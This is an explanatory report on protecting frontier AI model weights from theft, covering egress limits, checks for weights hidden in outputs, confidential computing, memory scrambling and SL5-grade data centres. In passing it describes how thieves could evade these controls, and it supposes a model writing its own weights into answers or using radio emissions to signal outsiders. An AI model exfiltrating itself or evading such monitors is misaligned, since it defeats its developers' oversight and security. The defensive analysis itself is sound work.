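The tests covered four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to carry stolen weights, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

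The check's 200-fold gain is relative to a thief who could fill every answer entirely with weights, which anyone who read an answer would notice. The gain is smaller against a thief who was already disguising the data as natural text.

The game also treats the weights as a random string, which cannot be compressed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests that a thief could compress them 16-fold, which would cut the 200 days to about 12.5. Both figures apply to a thief who receives every answer the service sends. A thief with only 0.2% of the accounts, the share assumed in the compression study, would need about 17 years even with the compressed file. Developers can therefore slow a theft greatly by making it hard to open thousands of fake accounts.

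The limit is tighter if the outside accomplice does not know the seeds and the way the software draws its random numbers meets some further conditions. If 2% of tokens are near-ties between two options, the thief can send little more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token answer. Sending an uncompressed terabyte would take about 800 billion such answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this picture is simplified, because a thief could search for prompts that produce more near-ties.

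False alarms could be a practical problem. The paper gives the rate as 1% of honest tokens in its abstract and 0.01% in its main text. At 1%, a typical 500-token answer would set off five false alarms, so a single alarm would be almost no evidence of theft. At 0.01%, only about one answer in 20 would set one off. At either rate, the security team has to combine evidence from many answers. The paper doesn't specify whether to group them by user, machine or time period, and each choice could miss a thief who spread the data differently.

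### What the check costs

Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the trusted server can process the complete answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this uses the chips three to five times more efficiently on short texts. Rechecking every answer would then take roughly a fifth to a third as much computing as generating them all, and more when prompts are long. Proving cryptographically that a model ran correctly would take hundreds or thousands of seconds per token, which is too slow for a busy service.

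A random sample of messages is usually enough to discover a slow theft. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample is about one message in 40,000.

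Sampling is less useful against a fast theft, which could be over before anyone reads the results. The developer could hold back each answer until it passes a check, but would then have to check every answer and make customers wait. Sampling therefore works best when combined with an egress limit that rules out a quick theft.

The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, which would give a thief more acceptable answers to choose from.

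### What the defender has to trust

The mathematical limits hold only if several other parts of the system are secure.

| What the scheme needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The checking server runs honest code | An intruder can make it approve anything |
| The log records every answer exactly as it left | The thief sends one answer and logs another |
| Nobody can predict which answers the server will check | The thief hides data in the others |
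| The checking server cannot leak the weights | Its own copy of the model gives the thief another target |
| The thief cannot influence the seeds | The thief picks seeds whose honest answers happen to spell out the data |
| Answers are the only way out | Data leaves in the timing of replies, or through a backup or a developer's account |

Some of these are easier to arrange than others. The checking server does not have to be fast or constantly online, so the developer can isolate it almost entirely and let it send out only its verdicts. A different team can run it on different software. Controlling the seeds needs more care, because Rinberg and colleagues let outside attackers choose seeds in their threat model but forbid it in their detailed list of assumptions. The developer would have to follow the stricter rule and generate the seeds itself.

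The check compares what the server sent with what the model would have written, so it catches a hacked server that changes the model's answers. It would miss a model that wrote parts of its own weights into an answer, because the trusted copy would write the same thing. This gap matters especially for a superintelligence, but Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case in a footnote. The check also doesn't stop a rival from training a new model on the answers, which requires no access to the weights.

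### Limits that companies have announced

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the main ones as established good practice, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. It calls egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the network, more unusual and experimental, and describes the company's own as "preliminary". Anthropic said it expected the limits to fall over time until a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed, even after breaking deeply into its systems.

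Anthropic has not published the rate it allows, so outsiders cannot do the calculation at the start of this section for Claude. Publishing the limit would let a thief stay just below it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* likewise leaves out some details of current protections to avoid informing attackers. But without the figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the limit would delay a thief for months or for an afternoon.

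In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed egress limits first among its notable controls, but claimed only that they made moving several terabytes slower and easier to detect. The programme as a whole did not cover state attackers with new zero-day techniques, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The August report also listed the limits, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The public version of the August report withholds caveats on six of the ten listed controls and does not identify them.

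### Do the limits get in the way?

RAND's experts were split over such limits, perhaps partly because they had different kinds of work in mind.

A strict limit on outgoing data barely affects a server that sends only text. At 1 megabit per second, a server can send 86.4 billion bits a day, enough for ten pages each to 360,000 people if their requests are spread evenly. That is probably far more people than one server could handle. If each person also wanted one image a day, the limit would allow for only about 7,000 people.

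A popular service has many servers, though, and the thief may control more than one. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the model. Even if each server were limited to 1 megabit per second, together they could send out a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The developer therefore has to limit the total rate as well, but that limit cannot be very low because customers also need the bandwidth. A service with 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text a day, sends about 280 megabits per second on average. At that rate, a thief could extract a terabyte in about eight hours. The sceptics are right that a limit alone cannot protect a service of this size without turning customers away, and this is the best argument for checking what the traffic contains.

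Developers also have to move whole models themselves. Anthropic offers its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies have to reach several companies' data centres. Any limit strict enough to stop a thief would also stop these transfers unless the developer made an exception for them. An attacker who could use that exception would avoid the limit. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls.

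The egress limits were useful even without catching a thief, because setting them required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also said that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and that working under egress limits was preparation for that. A public service would still need a way to send out its answers, perhaps through hardware that passes data in only one direction.

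## Protecting weights while the model is running

Developers limit outgoing data in case an intruder can already read the weights, but they would rather the intruder found only encrypted files. Encryption works well for weights on a disk or crossing a network, because they don't need to be readable there. But to answer a question, a chip has to multiply numbers from the request by the weights, which requires the true values of both. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere in the machine for as long as the service is online.

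Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rules it out for now as too immature for models of this size. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which hardware seals off part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. Even someone in full control of the machine's operating system cannot read what is inside.

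### How the weights get in

The paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic sets out a reference design. Simplified, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key server holds the key.
2. A machine in the data centre starts the enclave, which contains a program for loading and running models. The program itself has no secrets in it, so anyone may inspect it.
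3. The hardware measures the enclave's software by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. It then signs the fingerprint. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key server, along with a temporary public key that it has just generated.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the value the developer approved. If they match, it locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can unlock it, so an operator who copies the message gains nothing.
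6. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

A model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so the sealed area has to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs each produce an attestation and encrypt the data they exchange.

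An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved version has a bug that leaks memory, it will still pass attestation. The developer therefore has to audit the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. The most reliable way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker can start an outdated enclave with a known flaw, present a genuine attestation and receive the key.

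The most convenient key server is the cloud company's own key service, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there could edit the rule about who may decrypt. At SL4, the level meant to stop routine state operations, RAND requires the enclave to generate the key and never release it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this effectively means running the key server inside the enclave, which is difficult because some enclaves have no permanent storage. The six-step design uses an outside key server, so it does not meet SL4.

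### Separate guarantees for users and owners

A hospital that sends patient notes to a model wants nobody else to read them. The model's owner wants to stop anyone from copying the weights, including the cloud company or a customer that runs the model on its own premises. The same hardware can protect both the notes and the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent guarantees, and a service may offer only one.

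For example, a cloud company might decrypt each request and pass it to an enclave that keeps the weights secret. This protects the owner of the weights, but the cloud company can still read the hospital's notes. To prevent that, the hospital's software has to check the attestation itself and encrypt the notes so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The hospital, or someone it trusts, also needs to inspect the enclave's program. Otherwise, the hospital has to trust the owner's claim that the program doesn't save the notes.

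The owner's guarantee covers the weights only while the model is running, so an unencrypted backup elsewhere would still leave them exposed. For models that need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer may want to keep the weights from its own staff too, starting with the first stage of training.

### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off.

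| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU with tuned software | Under 1% |
| One GPU with software as shipped | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The protection barely slows the arithmetic, so nearly all of the added time comes from communication. Each instruction that the main processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated model that needed about 181 instructions for each step of an answer, the step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software bundled the instructions into one, the step took only 4% longer. Training slows down more because the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging encrypted data with one another.

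*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports similar slowdowns for Nvidia's system, under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. If a developer has engineers who can tune the software, speed is no longer a good reason to leave a model's weights unprotected.

### Where the protection breaks

Confidential computing works best against an attacker who has taken over a machine's software, and is much weaker against one with physical access to the machine. In 2025 university researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory to get around the encryption in Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can pass off any program as an approved enclave, and the key server will release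 the key that decrypts the weights.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory, which holds the weights during use, is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that it is. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's GPUs only control access to the memory and leave the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are more likely to be right, since they cite a detailed study of Nvidia's design, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security for granted. If so, someone who could probe the memory directly could read the weights. That is harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because manufacturers build this memory into the same package as the GPU.

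A machine can also leak information through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. Jain and colleagues note that timing attacks on AI hardware have so far revealed only coarse facts, such as a model's size or architecture. The key that decrypts the weights is a more worrying target because it is so short. At one bit per second, a side channel would take about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte of weights, but just over four minutes to leak a 256-bit key. A thief would still need the encrypted weights, but those may be in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could steal them now and wait years for a way to decrypt them.

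Nvidia restricts precise timers and profiling tools on protected GPUs, partly to close such channels. RAND's SL5 measures go further, requiring that every answer take a constant time to compute and that the equipment connecting the model to the outside world add random noise and delays.

Flaws in firmware, the low-level software built into chips and circuit boards, can undo this protection. A flaw might turn debugging back on or let another program read the sealed memory. A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several users, might let an attacker forge attestations. For SL5, RAND recommends that developers employ people to search these components for zero-days.

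The developer also has to trust the companies that make the equipment. An attacker who stole a manufacturer's signing keys could forge attestations, and one who tampered with chips before delivery could build in a way to bypass the protection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers companies that run a private model on someone else's machines. The operator of the machines never gets the unencrypted weights or the keys, but the developer relies on the supplier of the confidential-computing software to implement it correctly, patch it and enforce the rules for releasing keys. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of organisations that could betray the developer, but the ones that remain are very attractive targets for a state. The CIA and West German intelligence, for example, secretly bought Crypto AG and rigged the cipher machines it sold to other governments.

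Frontier models run on many GPUs at once, so the links between them also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not cover these links in their paper. Nvidia now encrypts traffic between GPUs in the same group, and according to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected group is one full rack of its Vera Rubin system. The protection does not cover traffic between racks, and it fails if even one machine lacks the feature.

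Weights are also harder to protect because large developers use several makes of chip. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A personal newsletter by elsiejang1, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reported that Google's AI chips did not yet support confidential computing. If that is still true, a thief could avoid the best-protected copies of Claude's weights and target a copy on a Google chip instead.

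### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for attackers who can read a GPU's memory but don't know how the software has arranged its contents. Such an attacker might control another customer's computer in the same data centre or a GPU on the same high-speed network, or might have attached a device to the wires. The arrangement is normally easy to guess because common software loads a model's layers in order and puts each one in a large continuous block.

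CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages. It can reshuffle the pages later, and it fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it. The model still runs normally because the software keeps a map of where everything is.

The researchers attacked their own system, CloakLM, using models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they copied the GPU's memory and rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also simulated a device listening to the connection between processor and GPU. The device could normally recover a small image classifier perfectly, but after shuffling, the recovered copy did no better than guessing.

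In tests, answers were no slower as long as the system reshuffled no more than about once every 1,000 steps. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The extra traffic made loading take about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add roughly 18 minutes for a terabyte if the rate held. This traffic is the weakest part of the defence. It raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a delay that would do little to stop a patient thief.

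The main result depends on how the attacker tried to put the pages back in order. The attacker had the model's architecture and a correct answer to check against, but only tried one order after another. This was bound to fail, because 64 megabytes is 32 pages, which have about 10³⁵ possible orders. Pages from the same layer may have similar statistical patterns that could help an attacker reorder them, but the experiment did not test this. The weights are also still unencrypted, so a thief could copy them first and work out the order later.

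Researchers have broken related methods that keep only a small part of the work in an enclave and disguise the weights before passing them to an unprotected GPU. *Game of Arrows* showed that rescaling and reordering the weights was not enough, because the proportions between the numbers survived. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke ArrowCloak, a scheme meant to hide those proportions as well, by exploiting regularities in the disguise. CloakLM works differently, so these attacks do not apply to it directly, but they are a reason not to trust a disguise that only its designers have tried to break.

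CloakLM also assumes that the computer running the model is secure. Anyone who controls its operating system, hypervisor or firmware can read the map, so CloakLM does not protect against the intruder in the previous section, who had already broken into that computer. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing and claim only that it makes theft more expensive.

### From 2024 to 2026

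RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it "not production-ready". It has since come into use. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the versions of the model and software it has approved. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technology to their main services.

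They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Companies still struggle to manage keys for thousands of machines, and they don't know how to investigate a break-in when nobody can look inside the enclave. Aarne's May 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, described the available tools as a patchwork without precise standards. More than a year later, Gekker and colleagues still found no common standard for attestation. Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing, which they attribute partly to a slowdown of 10% to 20%. That figure comes from earlier studies and has been superseded by the newer measurements.

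RAND's judgement is therefore out of date for a company that wants to protect its weights from a cloud provider's staff or an intruder who controls the operating system. It still holds for SL4, where RAND said the enclave had to withstand physical attacks. GPU enclaves in 2024 did not, and if Jain and colleagues are right about GPU memory, they still do not.

### Modules that never release the weights

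For SL5, RAND proposed building a new kind of hardware security module. Banks and internet companies keep their most important encryption keys in ordinary ones, which are sealed devices that use a key on request but have no command for revealing it. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves. It would answer requests and might allow some fine-tuning, but the hardware would have no way of sending the weights out.

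An ordinary enclave relies on approved software to keep the weights in, so a bug in that software could let them out. The module would instead enforce this restriction in its circuits, which RAND wants engineers to prove correct. Its case would resist drilling and probing. RAND asks for the case to meet level 6 of the American standard FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels, so this part of the specification needs more work.

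It is difficult to let users fine-tune a model safely. During training, a formula called a loss function scores the model's output. If users can write any formula, they can choose one whose score reveals a weight, and repeat this until they have all the weights. RAND would restrict the formulas and other settings so that nobody could extract the weights within the number of requests a module handles in its lifetime.

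RAND knew of no security module for frontier model weights in 2024, and in 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed designing and building one as future work. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among possible projects, with confidential computing fourth. An ordinary security module holds a few short keys, while one for a frontier model would hold terabytes and exchange data with many others at high speed. A popular service would also need to load the model onto new modules whenever demand rose. RAND left open whether modules should be able to pass weights to one another. If they could, a thief might only need to build a fake module convincing enough for a real one to send it the weights.

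## Data centres built to resist a state

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the level meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Two groups have since tried to turn the definition into something engineers can build. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, has drafted a standard for the networks where a company trains and studies its models. RAND has designed a more limited data centre that only runs finished models.

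### A standard for training and research

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of the Task Force's standard, published in March 2026. It assumes an attacker at OC5, the highest of RAND's grades. Such an attacker may want to corrupt or disable a model as well as steal it, so the standard covers more than RAND's levels did.

Their main intended user is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without people. By then, they argue, the company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to take the model off the internet. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Models that capable may exist before then. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years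 from building its successor autonomously.

The draft contains 43 controls, or specific requirements, in 10 families. They add to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. Reaching SL5 would also require most of the measures in existing high-security catalogues. Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings, hardware and staffing because these take longest. A company can change its login rules in weeks, but a shielded building takes years, and chip makers have to add security features before they finalise a design.

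### Inside the network

The SL5 network has no outside connection. It contains separate sections called Weight Enclaves, which are different from the enclaves inside chips described in the previous section. Every machine that reads the weights of a protected model is in a Weight Enclave, whether it trains the model, runs it or helps researchers study its inner workings. These machines run only code that the company has tested and signed in advance, so researchers cannot write a new program and run it there immediately. They run quick experiments elsewhere in the SL5 network, where AI models can also run experiments they have written themselves, in confined environments.

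Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, even if an attacker has defeated every other control. To stay under the limit, a company might remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or send out summaries of results. The draft does not yet specify the limit. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to take out, which is a less safe assumption if a thief can compress the weights 16-fold.

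Offices and other data centres connect through encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether this would protect a long-distance link from a state.

The buildings follow American government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. For comparison, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* specifies badges, fingerprint or similar checks, guards, and cameras with 90 days of records.

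Chips give off faint radio signals that a spy can pick up, so racks in a Weight Enclave need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

They doubt that a private company can do all this alone. A company can check applicants only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, which may not be enough to catch a foreign agent. Only the government and its contractors can use encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a programme for buying chips from trusted factories. The draft also lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings, but does not settle whether that certification means much without a government inspector.

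### A data centre that only answers questions

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) deals with the narrower problem of securing a facility that only runs trained models. The design divides the system into strict partitions connected by data diodes, devices that pass data in only one direction. The software stays fixed, and few people can get near the machines.

RAND concludes that such a facility "can be built today with proven technologies". This is consistent with its 2024 verdict, which concerned models connected to the internet and in ordinary use. RAND recommends the new design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because most customers could not work within its limits. Its conclusion is also a judgement about available parts. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so there is no finished building to test against attacks.

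In slides from March 2026, Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe how to arrive at a design of this kind. (Comer works at RAND.) They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre needs to do its job, and removed everything else. They think there is limited benefit in taking a general-purpose data centre and adding controls. Their five main choices each have a likely advantage and a likely cost:

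| Choice | How it hinders an attacker | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or intermittent service | Engineers never need an emergency connection | Answers may come late |
| Fixed software, no networking | No remote updates to hijack | Improvements have to wait |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Fewer unused features to exploit | Parts cost more and suit nothing else |
| Restricted physical deliveries | Fewer chances to bring in a rigged part | Repairs take longer |
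| Few people on site | Fewer people to bribe or threaten | Broken machines stay broken |

### One request and its answer

In a typical data diode, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so an intruder who takes over all its software still cannot send anything back. The following sequence is an illustration of how diodes and partitions could work together, not RAND's specification:

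1. An official types a question at a terminal outside the secure area.
2. A small computer at the entrance copies out the plain text, up to a fixed length, and discards everything else, including attachments that might hide malicious code.
3. The text crosses an inward diode into the partition that holds the model.
4. The model writes an answer. Staff loaded its weights and software earlier from physical media.
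5. A second small computer checks the answer's format and counts its size against a daily limit.
6. The answer crosses an outward diode and appears on the official's terminal.

Diodes make communication awkward because most internet software requires the receiver to confirm that a message has arrived, and a diode cannot carry the confirmation back. The sender has to include extra data for repairing errors or send everything twice, and sometimes the official will still have to ask again.

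The two diodes also form a loop, so if someone has tampered with the machine that runs the model, it could still hide pieces of the weights in its answers for an accomplice at the terminal to collect. The diodes do remove the two-way connection that hackers normally use to explore a network and send commands. All traffic has to pass through one of two small checkpoints, so the facility's security depends heavily on whether those checkpoints work.

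### What formal verification proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input, not just the ones tested. RAND wants formally verified protocols for everything that crosses between partitions.

The daily limit in step 5 is a simple example. Let L be the limit in bytes and c the number of bytes sent so far today. When a message of m bytes arrives, the program sends it and adds m to c only if c + m ≤ L. The specification requires that c never exceed L. At the start of the day c is 0, which is within the limit. After each message, c is either unchanged or equal to a new total that the program has just checked against the limit. So c never exceeds L, whatever sequence of messages arrives.

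This proof treats c as a number that can be as large as necessary, but many real programs store a count in 32 bits, which goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again at zero. Suppose L is 4 billion, c has reached 3.9 billion, and a thief submits a message of 400 million bytes. The program should refuse, but the total wraps round to about 5 million, so it sends the message and resets its count to 5 million. The thief can do this repeatedly. To rule out such errors, engineers have to prove properties of the actual code and circuits, which is why RAND describes its method as "concept-to-circuit".

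Even a flawless proof covers only what the specification mentions, and this specification does not distinguish bytes of an answer from bytes of the model. An attacker could also tamper with the clock that starts each new day or bribe whoever sets L. Thiergart and colleagues raise a subtler problem, in which an attacker combines permitted operations that are harmless separately but together leak the weights. They suggest verifying the combinations too, which is much more work.

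RAND keeps the verified parts small because verification takes so much work. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, notes that a leading AI company may have billions of lines of code. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo asks DARPA, the American military's research agency, to develop verification tools that non-specialists can use. Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud business are more optimistic in *The Great Security Update*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode presents formal methods as a way to harden critical infrastructure against attackers who use AI.

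Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) is a public online discussion of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. One objection was that AI systems may be too complex for these methods, which would then give developers false confidence. This is a serious worry for a whole company's software, but much less so for something as simple as a byte counter.

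### Trusting the suppliers

A proof about a chip's design no longer applies if somebody changes the chip in the factory. Fourteen of the Task Force's 43 controls concern buying equipment or managing suppliers. Companies would list every direct supplier, use more than one supplier where they can, X-ray important parts and hold subcontractors to the same rules. This is the least original part of the draft, since ten of the 14 controls mainly refer companies to existing federal guidance.

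It may also be the hardest part to carry out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make the main AI chips. The custom parts that Comer and Young prefer would narrow the choice of suppliers further. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, points out that attackers can also plant backdoors in cables, cooling equipment and power systems, and that AI data centres depend on some components made in China.

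In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. If a state has rigged 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Even a rigged chip in the sample might pass, because the tests check that the security features work and a careful saboteur would leave them working. Sampling is good for finding a manufacturer's mistakes but weak against an attacker who needs only a few bad chips. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also ask chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, where their customers can see very little.

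An attacker can stop a data centre by disrupting its power or cooling, without touching its models. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, reports official warnings that state-sponsored hackers are already positioning themselves on infrastructure networks for future attacks. A developer that rents space also faces a risk from other tenants. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company "can simply rent the server next door".

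### What existing standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well for their intended uses, which do not include AI training.

Ordinary security standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, which a firewall can inspect. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between chips, over links that have no inspection point and carry so much data that monitoring all of it may be impossible. Each server also has a small controller for remote management, and an intruder who gets into the management network can spread across the whole cluster. Training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which engineers need to recover from a crash but a thief could carry away. Stopping to investigate a suspected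 break-in wastes expensive computing time. Few standards outside classified work deal properly with stray radio signals.

IAPS found no security standard specific to AI data centres and recommended that NIST develop one in stages. NIST published a first draft in July 2026, and public comments closed on 25 September. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and list the threats to each. One threat is that someone renting part of a shared machine might break out of that part and reach another customer's data. They add that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways.

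They leave buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project. The SL5 Task Force began with most of those areas, so the two drafts fit together fairly well despite their separate origins, though private companies may ignore both.

### Why inference is easier to isolate

RAND's facility only runs models, and its restrictions would be far harder to work under in a training centre. Running a model takes one program, which can stay the same for months. Researchers training models write new code every day, and any new program might leak the weights, by accident or on purpose. A facility that only runs models also has less to protect. In the service Anthropic describes, a prompt goes through one server that handles customers' requests and another that runs the model, and only the second receives the weights.

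Training also moves far more data. When several groups of chips train a model together, they have to keep combining their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which is enough to send a ten-page answer to each of 67 million people.

The Task Force's draft confines each Weight Enclave to one building and forbids network links between enclaves, which causes trouble for companies that spread a training run over several sites. Any large transfer has to travel on encrypted disks. If a run needed 100,000 exchanges (an invented figure) and couriers made one trip a day, it would take 274 years. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day. Otherwise, a company would have to fit the whole run into one building. Thiergart and colleagues list this problem among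 the main questions they have not settled.

Attackers can also corrupt a model by planting material in the huge amounts of outside data used to train it. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but states that no known screening method is reliable against a skilled attacker. Hardware failures also disrupt training more than they disrupt a question-answering service. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that lasts weeks. A question-answering service can usually send the request to another machine, so it copes better with having few engineers on site.

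A secure inference site protects a model only from the day it arrives. If the company trained the model in an ordinary data centre, a spy may already have copied it. Nevo suggests that secure inference sites could serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. That would work if the company moved the model quickly and nobody had been spying on it beforehand.

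### Money and a national sprint

Encryption on the chips reduces speed by only a few per cent when engineers tune the software well. The greater loss is probably people's time, since researchers at an SL5 site would have to wait for approval of their code, work without wireless devices and travel to a shielded room to work. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and some features cannot be added later at all. Companies are building AI data centres at a record pace, so each year's delay leaves more buildings that would be hard to convert.

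Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security project, but less striking next to the industry's other spending. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend $20 billion on computing and infrastructure in about six months.

Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this security voluntarily. A backdoor that a foreign state plants for a future war does not hurt a company's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. He therefore proposes a two-to-three-year national sprint led from the White House. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then fund small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, as the Department of Energy's national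 laboratories are. Meanwhile, officials would trace the supply chain for AI hardware from factory to data centre, including shipping routes, and might stockpile critical parts.

The idea has support outside RAND. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. But government ownership would not protect a model from the government itself, a danger that RAND's 2024 study acknowledged but mostly set aside. Nevo presents the sprint as a way to have SL5 ready in case the country needs it, which defers the decision about who should control such a site.

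His plan also includes quarterly test attacks by the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command, using real zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of staff playing rogue employees. Commercial testers cannot imitate a state's best operations, so these exercises would give much better evidence than expert opinion about whether an SL5 design works. They could begin at the pilot sites, before anyone commits tens of billions to the full-scale ones.

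## Staff, insiders and research secrets

The researchers who build a model know how to build another one, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave work. Even if a company keeps its weights in a shielded building, the methods used to produce them are still in code on laptops, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. Limits on outgoing data hardly protect these methods. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to leave a network, but a one-page description of a training method takes about a fortieth of a second. An employee can also explain the method to someone in person, without using the network.

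Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods algorithmic insights if they are new and materially improve AI systems. The definition includes the code that implements an idea, but not weights, raw data or chips.

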